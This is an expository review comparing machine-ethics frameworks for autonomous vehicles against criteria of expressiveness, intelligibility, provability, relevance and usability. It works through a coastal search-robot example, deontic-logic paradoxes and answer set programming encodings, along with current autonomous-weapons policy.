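# Comparing machine-ethics frameworks: expressiveness, intelligibility, provability, relevance and usability

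## The five criteria and the frameworks they are used to compare

Machine ethics is the field of research that draws on computer science and moral philosophy to try to make robots and software behave in morally acceptable ways. Unlike the older field of computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers, it deals with what the machines themselves do. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) made this distinction in *Why Machine Ethics?*, using the example of a driverless train running out of control towards a fork, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. They asked whether the software should take account of who is standing where, and if so, how. The driverless trains then in service had no way of representing such considerations.

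Most engineered products can be tested against their purpose. A good chess program wins games, and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors. Allen and colleagues observed that moral behaviour has no such task description, because people disagree about what it requires. Fourteen years later, Nallur's (2020) survey, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, still found no consensus on which ethical theory suits any particular domain. People therefore cannot choose between two systems by running both and counting their successes.

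That person can compare the framework inside each system, which consists of the language people use to state ethical rules and the method the machine uses to apply them. A norm is a single rule in a framework about what the machine must, may or must not do.

### Explicit ethical agents

Some machines affect people without containing an ethical framework. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how much ethics they have in them. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations in its design. A cash machine, for example, dispenses the right sum, checks the balance and often caps daily withdrawals, but it has no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent holds general principles or rules, identifies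 the ethically relevant facts of a situation and decides what to do, including when its principles conflict. A full ethical agent does this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, since full ones might never exist and implicit ones were too modest a goal. Most later work has followed that advice. The comparison of frameworks only makes sense for explicit agents, because their norms are written down and can be read, debated and checked. With an implicit agent such as a cash machine, the reviewer has to infer the designer's norm from the code.

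Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that explicit agents are not full moral agents, so whoever develops or deploys them remains responsible for ensuring that their reasoning is ethical.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

The usual names for the different ways of putting norms into a machine come from *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). In a top-down approach, people translate an ethical theory or a rulebook into something a program can apply. An early program called Jeremy did this for utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. The user roughly estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, and how likely that was, and the program returned the action with the greatest net pleasure. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples.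 Delphi, a large neural network, was trained on a huge collection of people's moral judgements to judge everyday situations.

Hybrids mix the two. One is GenEth, which Dennis and Fisher (2018) describe in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. Ethicists tell the program what a machine should do in particular cases. It learns a general principle from their answers, expressed as inequalities over scores for features such as privacy and patient safety. It then applies the principle to new cases and can cite it to explain a choice.

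Top-down work can lose or distort human knowledge when encoding it, because that knowledge is seldom precise enough for a program. Bottom-up systems may learn the wrong rule, or fail on cases unlike their training data. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) concede in their survey, *Computational Machine Ethics*, that whether a system counts as bottom-up or hybrid can depend on who is classifying it.

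Top-down, hybrid and purely learned systems differ in how far anyone can check the result. For top-down systems, Dennis and Fisher note, engineers can draw on a long history of methods for proving things about programs. The same methods work on a hybrid that writes out what it has learned as explicit norms. For a purely learned system, the best available proofs give only probabilities and rest on strong assumptions, so engineers have to rely on testing. Allen, Smit and Wallach argued in 2005 that different strategies call for different criteria of success. This is a fair objection to using a single list, because a list that rewards proof favours top-down systems from the start. However, the person who has to answer for a system needs much the same things whichever way engineers built it. They need to be able to set its limits, understand it, and have some ground for believing that it will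 keep to those limits.

### Verification and validation

A smart home that Dennis and Fisher helped to develop shows the difference between two kinds of checking that are easy to confuse. The home controls its own lights and can try to evacuate the people inside. Its developers gave it the principle of double effect, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology for actions that have both good and bad results. The good must outweigh the bad, and the bad must be neither intended nor a means to the good. The developers then scored people being safe at +10 and the lights being on at −1, because lamps use electricity.

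Now a fire breaks out at night. Evacuating with the lamps on scores 10 − 1 = 9. But the program also traces causes, and here the lamps let people see, so they leave and are safe. Having the lamps on has a negative score and is a means to a good result, so the program rules the plan out. Evacuating without the lamps also fails, because nobody leaves in the dark. The problem does not arise by day, so a developer who tested the system only at noon would have missed it.

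Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, the written statement, often in logic, of what it must do. Dennis and Fisher phrase this as "have we implemented the system correctly?" The home applied the principle just as its developers had formalised it, so verification would have found nothing wrong. Validation, which they phrase as "have we implemented the correct system?", is checking that the specification matches what the responsible people want, and the home failed badly at this.

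They argue that the case refutes the common view that a system is correct by construction once stakeholders have signed off an explicit statement of their values. The formal model looked straightforward, but the people who wrote it still overlooked a consequence of their own rules. The developers also could not agree on a repair, although Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lamps, which would make it a side effect instead of a means.

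Model checking, an automatic search of every possible run of a model for a violation of a stated property, can serve both purposes. If the property is "the program always picks the least bad option by its own theory", the search verifies the implementation. If it is "whenever there is a fire, the home evacuates, day or night", the search tests the rules themselves against what people want, but only for situations that somebody has thought to write down.

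### The criteria of 2022

The list from which the five criteria come is the work of a group at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, and the defence company Raytheon. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, began from the way armed forces already hold people to account, through international humanitarian law and rules of engagement, the orders that say when and how a unit may use force. In those arrangements they found four implicit requirements and carried them over to robots:

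- Predictability: the methods of control must be reliable enough for people to predict the robot's behaviour in any situation.
- Authority: qualified, well-informed humans must have ultimate control over outcomes, if only indirectly.
- Responsibility: only humans can bear moral responsibility, so every failure must trace back to a specific human party, such as a programmer, a manufacturer, an operator or the leadership.
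- Liability: the parties involved must be able reasonably to foresee the outcomes for which they will answer.

The criteria come from a different place, namely what the authors call two decades of research and operational experience, much of it with underwater vehicles. They give four headings:

- Expressiveness: the framework can state real missions at a useful level of detail, including actions and goals, decision criteria, sequence and constraints, and it lets people break goals down into smaller ones.
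- Relevance and Intelligibility: the framework fits smoothly into the military and civil arrangements by which humans already control and decide things. It follows, they write, that everyone who develops or uses the robot must understand the framework and how their own choices contribute to its behaviour.
- Provability and Tractability: the framework supports proofs that robots will behave ethically, and above all that they will comply with constraints.
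- Developmental Usability: developers of real control systems can use the framework easily, across platforms and programming languages.

The four headings become five criteria when relevance and intelligibility are separated, as they should be, because neither guarantees the other. A team could encode a hospital's medication policy clause by clause in a logic that no nurse can read. It could also write one page of plain rules that everyone understands but that match nothing in the hospital's procedures. Tractability, meaning that a proof finishes with the time and memory available, can stay under provability because an unfinished proof gives no assurance. The authors gave up checking missions in the programming language Prolog because the problem was potentially undecidable, meaning there might be no procedure that always finishes with the right yes-or-no answer.

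The criteria match the requirements less closely than the layout suggests. Brutzman and colleagues tie intelligibility to responsibility and liability, and proof to predictability and control. They justify usability by the desire for wide application, which is on neither list. Authority has no criterion of its own. A commander who can read the rules and has seen a proof has some control, but no criterion covers whether a person can override the machine during a mission.

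In setting out the criteria, they name one conflict, between provability and expressiveness, because a rich and powerful way of describing missions may not lend itself to proof. This is partly because each yes-or-no condition that the norms depend on doubles the number of combinations to check. For example, ten conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and thirty produce more than a billion. Loops add to the difficulty because a mission that can repeat a step can run forever. For that reason the group at first restricted loops, and later allowed them on condition that each had a time limit. The paper later remarks that a rival's detailed representation may be hard for commanders to follow, which suggests that expressiveness can also conflict with intelligibility.

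The five criteria need some care in use because they come with no scale or test. The people who proposed them also built one of the frameworks compared, and judged that it did well. They also use "validation" for logical checks that a mission complies with its constraints, which is usually called verification.

### Other lists

Others have drawn up lists for related purposes. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) classified 48 ethical machines from 49 papers. Zhong and colleagues sorted newer work by the source of its ethics, how it makes decisions and how it is evaluated. Dennis and Fisher (2018) looked for practical demands common to a handful of working systems. The table shows the nearest equivalents side by side.

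| Criterion from 2022 | Tolmeijer and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Dennis and Fisher, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Room for more than one kind of ethics | None | Several ethical features in play at once |
| Relevance | Specific to a domain or general | General or domain-specific rules | None |
| Intelligibility | Explanations, user interface | None | Scrutability |
| Provability and tractability | Model checker or logical proof | Formal methods, computational efficiency | Verifiability |
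| Usability | Published details and code | None | None |
| No equivalent | Tests against lay, expert or legal judgement | Ethical performance | Real time, proactivity, mixed evidence |

The bottom row matters most. None of the criteria in the 2022 list covers whether the machine's decisions are good. Zhong and colleagues call this ethical performance and divide it into normative evaluation, which compares behaviour with a set of guidelines, and descriptive evaluation, which compares it with what people judge to be right. The omission is defensible, because a framework is a tool for stating norms and the quality of the decisions depends largely on the norms people put into it. Still, a system could score well on all five criteria and consistently enforce a bad rule.

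Tolmeijer's survey records whether each system was supported by a test, a proof, a few example scenarios, or nothing. More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one. The 2025 survey found that evaluation was still often missing. Nearly half of the papers on top-down systems reported none, although these systems lend themselves best to proof, while most papers on bottom-up systems did report one. A buyer should therefore check whether anyone has actually proved the properties of a system described as provable.

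Tolmeijer and colleagues also considered end users, whereas the 2022 criterion is about developers. Only about 35% of the machines explained their output, about one in five had a user interface, and roughly three in four needed a person to prepare the input by hand. Some of this is excusable in prototypes, but a framework that is pleasant for developers to program in can still be very hard for end users to work with.

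Dennis and Fisher add the time pressure of operation, since much ethical reasoning has to happen in real time. A robot that detects someone walking towards a hazard has a fraction of a second to respond, whereas a program advising a committee has minutes. This speed differs from tractability in the 2022 sense, which concerns how long a proof takes before the machine goes into service. A framework may be quick to run and slow to prove things about, or the reverse.

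They also want machines to be proactive. A runtime monitor, which checks proposed actions during operation and blocks those that break a rule, can stop a robot from pushing somebody into a hole but cannot send it to pull them back. They stress that a machine needs several ways of finding out which ethical facts hold, because a simulation can predict a collision but gives little information about a loss of privacy. Brutzman and colleagues assume that their robots can recognise when a breach is imminent.

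Scrutability is broader than intelligibility because it includes reading the rules beforehand, getting an explanation after a decision, and reconstructing the reasoning after an accident. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) go further, arguing that verified ethical behaviour does not by itself justify trust, because the machine must also be able to explain its decisions. Their argument is persuasive for systems that work among the public, who will never see the proof. However, Dennis and Fisher's list omits relevance and ease of development, the two criteria that the naval group seems to have learned from its years at sea.

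### The frameworks under comparison

A finite-state machine is a fixed set of states with rules for moving from one to the next. In a finite-state mission graph, the states are goals, such as searching an area, and arrows show where the mission goes when a goal succeeds, fails permanently or meets an ethical constraint. The naval group's missions take this form. A description-logic ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines classes of things, such as vehicles, goals and constraints, and the relations that must hold between them. A program called a reasoner checks whether a particular mission fits the definitions.

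Answer set programming represents norms as rules that allow exceptions. For example, a care robot might hand over tablets if the doctor has prescribed them and nothing shows that the patient has refused. A solver then finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules together.

Deontic logics add "ought", "may" and "must not" to ordinary logic. Dyoub and colleagues think they suit codes that resemble law but not theories that judge acts by their consequences, although one project in their review used a utilitarian deontic logic.

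Verified agent programs choose among plans using explicit rules about their beliefs, goals and intentions. A model checker then examines every case the developers have modelled. In one study, Dennis, Fisher and others ranked the harms an uncrewed aircraft might do in an emergency landing, treating harm to people as the worst. They then checked that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

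Another group of frameworks uses numbers. A Markov decision process describes a task as states, actions, probabilities and rewards, and a planner computes the course of action with the highest expected reward. A constrained decision process also rules out any course of action that breaks a stated norm, however high its expected reward. In reinforcement learning, nobody needs to know the probabilities beforehand, because the machine tries actions and adjusts to the rewards and penalties that follow. Designers can include ethics by giving extra reward for conduct that people approve of.

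Analogical reasoning compares a new situation with stored cases and carries over what applied to the closest match. SIROCCO, an early system related to this approach, retrieved the professional codes and past cases relevant to a given problem in engineering ethics and left the verdict to the engineer.

Language models given written rules are the newest family of frameworks, and the 2022 paper does not list them among the rival frameworks. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text, and its operators can give it norms in ordinary prose, in its instructions or its training material. Zhong and colleagues discuss such models mainly as systems to be scored on collections of moral judgements. They are hard to place in Moor's scheme because their norms are written out explicitly, but the method that applies those norms is in the network's learned weights,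 where nobody can read it as a list of steps.

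## Starting with relevance: the deployment and the rules already in force

How well a framework can express norms depends on the deployment. Answer set programming may suit a care home, where most rules have exceptions, but do badly on a minehunting ship. A comparison should therefore start with one particular deployment and the norms that already hold there, before turning to the frameworks. People who start from a favourite framework can easily end up collecting the norms it expresses well. Relevance should be the first criterion, because a team cannot judge it without listing the rules, roles and procedures already in force.

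### Choosing the deployment

"An underwater robot" is too vague a description for choosing a framework, because it doesn't specify how far the machine will be from the people in charge, how long it will be out of contact, what harm it could do or whether anyone will try to deceive it. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) worked through four naval missions that get harder in these respects. In the first, a vehicle helps to recover a sailor who has fallen overboard, with the ship close by. In the second, it tracks a drifting lifeboat a long way from its commander. In the third, it overtakes pirates who are trying to seize a merchant ship, warns them and, if a commander authorises it, attacks. In the fourth, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to give off the electromagnetic signals of a warship.

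From these missions Brutzman and colleagues derived four levels of qualification for vehicles, similar to the qualification cards that sailors complete. A framework that is adequate at the first level could be useless at the fourth, where the vehicle must hold fire until a human confirms the ship's identity.

The sea makes ethical control easier. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) point out that charts show most seabed installations, that trawlers and diving operations are easy to locate, and that few civilians move about underwater. The group also holds, in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, that telling friend, foe and neutral apart is much simpler at sea than on land. Underwater use is therefore a fairly easy test for a framework, and a buyer who wants one for a city street should ask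 for other evidence.

One example is an unarmed robot that searches a strip of coastal seabed for wreckage and missing people. It works for hours without contact, because radio hardly penetrates seawater. A shipping lane crosses the search area, part of which is a marine reserve that the robot must not enter.

### Who commands, builds and answers for it

A coastguard officer approves each search, and an operator on a support boat launches the robot. The manufacturer's engineers build it with whoever writes its norms. Any of these people, or the organisation that bought the robot, may have to answer for an accident. The team should put a name or job title against each role, since a blank usually means that nobody has accepted the responsibility yet.

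For the Navy, Brutzman and colleagues recommended bringing in the warfare directorates, the squadrons that operate uncrewed vehicles, and the type commanders, who keep each class of ship or aircraft ready for service. A civil operator would need a longer list. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineers' association IEEE, can help in drawing it up because it sets separate levels of transparency for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. Divers and fishing crews also belong on the list because, although they neither command the robot nor answer for it, they are the people it is most likely to hurt.

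### Collecting the norms

The naval group starts designing a new mission by asking how humans do the job today, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*. For a search at sea, the answer is spread across written orders, safety procedures, the chart, and the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972, which sailors call the rules of the road. A military mission adds the law of war and the rules of engagement. Forces often keep their rules of engagement secret, so an outsider can only partly judge a framework's relevance to those rules.

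CNA (2021), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, provides a model for collecting norms. Its analysts drew 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomy in weapons. They worded each one as a question that a buyer could easily turn into a "shall" statement, the usual form of a requirement in a contract. The search robot needs a much shorter list, but the same care helps. Each line should state one norm and give its source, its date and the person with the authority to change it.

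Some existing norms can apply to uncrewed vehicles unchanged. When two power-driven vessels are crossing and might collide, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way, and converging aircraft follow a similar rule. Other norms were written for crewed vehicles. The collision regulations require a proper look-out "by sight and hearing", and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea places the duty to help people in distress on the master of a ship. An uncrewed vehicle has no master, so lawyers and regulators have to decide who takes over that duty before a team can write it down in any framework.

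In 2013, Brutzman and colleagues listed constraints common to civil and military missions and found that most ethical decisions were a matter of observing limits on action. They noted that they still had to align the list with sources including the rules of the road and the rules of engagement.

Standards on ethical design contain few norms that a robot could follow directly, but they help in other ways. BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, takes designers through a robot's ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy, much as a safety assessment takes them through physical ones. IEEE 7007, published in 2021, is an ontology of norms, agents and responsibility that can stop two teams from using "operator" in different senses. All of these standards are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes them binding, so the list should record whether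 one has.

### Norms that are changing

A list of norms goes out of date, sometimes quickly. Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the new text still requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the date of the latest update.

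*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Anyone who plans to work from the 2023 text should first check the Pentagon's directives website to see whether it is still in force. The definitions matter particularly because they determine which machines the norms apply to. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that they needed updating and that people were applying them inconsistently.

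Military doctrine is also changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its principles for choosing targets, about a year and a half after the previous one, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The newest public edition dates from 2018. The revision describes current practice, in which a human initiates actions, and future systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A framework built around a human who starts every action might therefore fit today's doctrine but be a poor fit for the doctrine of a few years from now.

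No new international rules on autonomous weapons are binding yet. On 21 November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains.

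The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. If states ban the unpredictable ones, predictability will become a legal requirement for autonomous weapons, and what a framework can prove will also count towards its relevance.

### Vague norms and true-or-false constraints

Many of the norms on such a list have no precise test. The collision regulations call for a "safe speed", and Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The hardest case is proportionality in the law of war, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and experienced officers and lawyers can disagree about the same strike. Brutzman and colleagues mix this principle with a separate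 one, that a force should use no more violence than its objective needs, and call the mixture "vaguely-defined and imprecisely quantifiable".

Yet their method requires that a sensor, a simulation or a supervising human can determine whether each constraint is true or false, because their missions branch on the answers. When every constraint either holds or fails and the mission has no loops, the number of paths is finite, and a person or a program can check them all. The mission has no branch for an answer of "it depends". Relevance therefore conflicts with provability, because a team that carries the law over exactly as it stands will be able to prove very little about the resulting norms.

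The group would refer such decisions to a commander. The vehicle works alone in normal conditions, but it can recognise when a manoeuvre might run into a moral or legal restriction. It then either aborts and goes home or flags the decision for command. In the 2013 paper's example, an enemy submarine escapes into a prohibited marine preserve. The vehicle's commander decides whether to follow it, just as the captain of a crewed submarine might refer the question to a superior.

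The team has replaced "Is this attack proportionate?", which has no true-or-false answer, with "Has a commander authorised this attack?", which does. This is a good reply as far as it goes, since the judgement stays with a person who already has to make it. But the proof now establishes only that the robot will ask, not that the commander's answer will be right. The robot also has to recognise when to ask. A chart shows the edge of a marine preserve, but not the point at which an attack starts to endanger civilians. Finally, the robot has to be able to reach someone. If it cannot, it can only abort, which is a safe default for an attack but could be fatal for a person in the water.

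A team can also replace the vague norm with a precise one, for instance by capping speed at four knots near divers where the regulations call for a safe speed. Officers do something similar when they write rules of engagement. But the cap is a new norm that will sometimes be too strict and sometimes too lax, so someone with the proper authority should approve it as a change.

### A score for relevance

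Relevance has two parts that a team can measure. The first is the share of existing norms that the team can write in the framework without changing their meaning. After one person has written a norm in the framework, a second person, who has not seen the original, translates it back into plain language. The person responsible for the norm then compares the two versions, and the norm is classed as intact, referred to a human, or changed or lost. The second part is approval, which the team measures by showing the new form to the people who sign orders today and finding out how many could sign it with their present training and in the time they normally have.

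The figures below are invented, for a list of 40 norms and five approving officers.

| | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30 (75%) | 24 (60%) |
| Referred to a human | 4 (10%) | 14 (35%) |
| Changed or lost | 6 (15%) | 2 (5%) |
| Officers able to approve | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Framework A keeps a higher share of norms intact, but many buyers should prefer B, which distorts fewer norms and leaves the officers in charge. If the machine will be out of contact for hours, the 14 referrals could make A the better choice. A single number would hide these differences, so it is better to report the four rows separately.

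The share is also easy to manipulate. Splitting one simple rule into five lines turns one easy success into five, so the team should settle the list before anyone tries a framework, and the framework's builders should not draw it up alone. Some norms also matter more than others. Losing a ban on attacking hospital ships is worse than losing a dozen reporting rules, so the team should mark in advance the norms whose loss would rule a framework out. Brutzman and Blais (2021), in *Meaningful Metrics for Demonstrating Ethical Supervision of Unmanned Systems*, warn that people too easily stretch the measurements they know how to take into the conclusions they want. For example, a language model would score well on the first part because its operators can paste in the existing rules word for word, but that score would not show how the model will apply them.

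### Six norms for testing

Writing all 40 norms in every candidate framework would take too long, but a handful that differ in form will show each framework's weaknesses. The first norm here comes from the naval group's example mission, and the others are illustrations for the search robot.

1. **Stay at least 1,000 m from shipping lanes or at least 20 m deep.** This is a plain limit with an "or" in it. It also has a scope, because in the naval mission it covers the searching, sampling and rendezvous but not the final trip to the recovery point.
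2. **Ask permission before a named action**, such as lifting an object off the seabed. Every referral to a commander takes this form. The framework must be able to represent the human's answer, and also what the robot does if none arrives.
3. **Rank a rescue above a no-entry zone.** Two norms conflict and one has to give way. The law of the sea contains a similar ranking, since a ship passing through foreign waters must normally keep moving but may stop to help people in danger. Brutzman and colleagues assumed in 2022 that the mission plan had already settled such priorities.
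4. **If the robot has entered the zone, it must leave and report.** This norm applies only after a breach, which a strong current could easily cause. It is no use in a framework that treats breaches as impossible.
5. **Never use a harm as the means to a good.** This is the part of double effect that tripped up the smart home. Sonar noise that disturbs seals is a side effect, so the norm allows it. Cutting a fishing net to free a trapped diver is a harm used as a means, so the norm forbids it, and hardly anyone would want that. A good test should bring this out.
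6. **Act only if the probability of harm is below a limit**, say one in a thousand. The answer is true or false once someone supplies an estimate, so the uncertainty moves into the estimate.

The six do not include a deadline, and a team whose own rules are full of deadlines should add one.

### Why trolley problems make a poor test set

Allen and colleagues described a runaway train, a version of the well-known trolley problem. As a test case, it hardly separates one framework from another. Nearly every framework can express both "save the greater number", which takes a comparison of two integers, and "never steer towards a person", which takes a single prohibition. The team can't mark the machine's choice instead, because there is no agreed answer. The case also involves only one decision, with every fact known, so it includes no permission, no breach to put right and no estimate of risk.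 It can't test relevance either, because no coastguard has a procedure for it.

The hospital ship is a better kind of hard case. Brutzman and colleagues ran it in two versions. In one, the defenders react at once to the warship's signals and send a swarm of robots against a friendly or neutral ship, which is a war crime. In the other, ethical constraints and a more deliberate procedure prevent the automatic counterattack. Everyone in the scenario agrees not to attack hospital ships. The difficulty is identifying the ship, and a framework can help by making the vehicle wait for a human to confirm what it is.

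Trolley problems do have uses. Some versions depend on whether a death is a means or a side effect, which makes them good practice for the fifth norm. The Naval Postgraduate School lists a paper in which Peggy Wu and colleagues adapt the trolley problem to a search and rescue at sea. They use it to demonstrate a way of scoring actions both by their outcomes and by whether their motives could hold universally. A dilemma suits that purpose because they are studying the disagreement between ethical theories.

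## Testing expressiveness: writing the same norms in each framework

Each of the six test norms for the search robot takes one line in English. To test a framework's expressiveness, a team writes all six in the framework's language and records whether each can be expressed fully, only through a workaround, or not at all. A workaround gives the right behaviour in this deployment but leaves part of the norm's meaning outside the encoding, usually in a label or in a decision the designer made beforehand.

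The languages compared here include the mission graph, description logic and answer set programming. Temporal logic adds "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Standard deontic logic adds O, read as "it ought to be that". The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, describes how events start and stop properties of the world. A property normally lasts until some event stops it. One group in Paris runs the event calculus inside answer set programming. Another, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, built it into the deontic cognitive event calculus, which also has operators for what agents believe, intend and ought to do.

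### Limits and permissions

The shipping-lane norm keeps the working robot at least 1,000 m from a lane or at least 20 m deep. In four of the languages it looks like this:

- **Temporal logic:** □(working → (far ∨ deep)), where □ means "always", → means "if … then" and ∨ means "or".
- **Standard deontic logic:** working → O(far ∨ deep).
- **Description logic:** SafePosition ≡ (distance ≥ 1000) ⊔ (depth ≥ 20), where ≡ defines a class and ⊔ is "or" for classes.
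- **Answer set programming:** `:- working(T), distance(D,T), D < 1000, depth(Z,T), Z < 20.` A rule with nothing before the arrow is a ban, so no solution may contain everything that follows it.

The answer set version expresses the whole norm. In temporal and deontic logic, "far" and "deep" are only propositions that are true or false, so other software has to measure the distance and depth. The description-logic version represents the measurements in metres but not time, so a reasoner can apply it to the waypoints of a written plan but not to a robot drifting at sea. A mission graph expresses even less. The designer attaches a constraint called, say, "lane" to the searching, sampling and rendezvous goals, and Brutzman and colleagues describe the conditions behind such names in text and diagrams outside the model. The graph does handle the norm's scope simply, because the designer leaves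 the constraint off the trip home.

The permission norm suits the mission graph well. "Ask to lift the object" becomes a goal. The robot lifts the object if the goal succeeds, and goes on searching if the officer refuses or the time runs out. In temporal logic the norm is ¬lift W granted, where ¬ means "not" and W is the weak form of "until". The robot does not lift before permission comes, and the formula still holds if permission never comes. With the strong "until", the specification would fail whenever the officer declined to answer.

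In answer set programming, `not` means "there is no proof that", so the ban `:- occurs(lift(X),T), not permitted(lift(X),T).` rules out lifting any object X without proof of permission. Description logic instead treats missing facts as unknown. A team can write that every lifting goal has some permission goal before it, but given a plan with no permission step, the reasoner infers that one must exist somewhere instead of reporting a fault. Brutzman and colleagues encountered this problem and also found the reasoner treating two named things as one. They are trying SHACL, a language for checking data against a required shape, as a remedy.

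### Ranking a rescue above a no-entry zone

Suppose a diver is in trouble inside the marine reserve. In standard deontic logic, the team would like to write O(rescue) and O(¬enter), then say which matters more. But the rescue requires entry, so O(rescue → enter) also holds, and O(enter) follows. One of the logic's axioms rules out having both O(enter) and O(¬enter), so the two duties produce a contradiction before anyone can rank them.

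The team can instead write the exception into the ban, as ¬rescue → O(¬enter). Temporal logic can express the same exception as □(inside → rescuing), and description logic can express it with a class of all goals except rescues. In a mission graph, the designer leaves the no-entry constraint off the rescue goal. All of these record the result of a ranking but not the ranking itself, so the next conflict needs another exception. Someone has to check all 780 pairs in a list of 40 norms, although few of them will ever conflict.

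Exceptions come naturally to answer set programming. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, worked through an old example about table manners, in which you must not eat with your fingers unless someone serves you asparagus, and then you must. Replace the asparagus with a rescue inside the zone and the encoding carries over:

```
rescue :- not -enter, not rescue.
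:- rescue, not enter.
```

The minus sign means "provably false". Unless some other rule or fact establishes a rescue, the solver rejects any solution in which the robot hasn't stayed out. Once there is a rescue, the first line no longer applies and the second requires entry. Gupta and colleagues also mention work with soft constraints, which a solver may break for a penalty. A team can rank the two harms explicitly by giving the loss of a life a higher penalty level than a trespass.

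### What the robot must do after a breach

Standard deontic logic mishandles the breach norm, under which a robot that has entered the zone must leave and report, although this norm looks easier than the ranking. It is a contrary-to-duty norm, which means it applies only when someone has already broken another norm. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed the problem with such norms in 1963, using the example of a man called Jones who ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, ought not to tell them if he doesn't go, and doesn't go.

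For the robot, let e stand for "the robot enters the zone" and r for "the robot sends a breach report". The coastguard wants no false alarms, so there are four statements:

1. O(¬e): the robot ought to stay out.
2. O(¬e → ¬r): it ought to be that if the robot stays out, it sends no breach report.
3. e → O(r): if it enters, it ought to report.
4. e: a current carries it in.

An officer would readily accept all four statements. The logic's axiom K allows the step from O(p → q) and O(p) to O(q). Applying K to the no-false-alarm norm and the ban on entry gives O(¬r), so the robot ought not to report. But the entry and the reporting norm together give O(r), so the robot ought to report. Under axiom D, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so the four statements contradict each other.

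The problem comes from the step that produced O(¬r), which applies a duty from the world where the robot stayed out to a world where it is inside. Logicians call this step deontic detachment, and they call the step from an actual entry to the duty to report factual detachment. Standard deontic logic permits both.

The problem goes beyond reporting, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Dropping D doesn't help much. K, together with the rule that every logical truth is obligatory, still leads from O(r) and O(¬r) to O(q) for any q, including "sink the ferry". This is called deontic explosion. The first three statements are consistent on their own, so a team that checks its norms for consistency before launch will find nothing wrong. The contradiction appears when the robot crosses the boundary, so the test for this norm has to include the breach as a fact.

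Moving the O to write the reporting norm as O(e → r) removes the contradiction but makes the norm trivial. "If e then r" is true whenever e is false, so O(e → r) already follows from the ban on entry, as does O(e → q) for any q.

The duty to leave causes trouble even without the rule against false alarms. A robot can only leave a zone that it has entered, so "leaves" implies "enters", and the logic derives O(enters) from O(leaves), which contradicts the ban. Forrester's paradox has the same problem: one ought not to kill, but someone who does kill ought to kill gently. Attaching times to the duties removes the robot's contradiction, since the ban applies before the entry and the duty to leave applies after. Times don't help in a case that Gupta and colleagues repeat, because all of its conditions hold at the same moment. There ought to be no dog, there ought to be a warning sign if there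 is a dog and none if there isn't, and there is a dog.

Dyadic deontic logic replaces O(q) with O(q | p), "given p, it ought to be that q". A common reading ranks the possible situations from better to worse and counts O(q | p) as true when q holds in the best situations where p holds. Here the best situation is that the robot stays out and sends no report. Entering and reporting is worse, as is a false alarm, and entering without reporting is worst. The best situation overall has no entry, so the ban holds. The best situation without an entry has no report, and the best with an entry has one, so the norms about reporting hold too, whether or not the robot enters. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) obtains this result for Jones, whose four sentences are contradictory in the usual system but consistent with a two-place operator.

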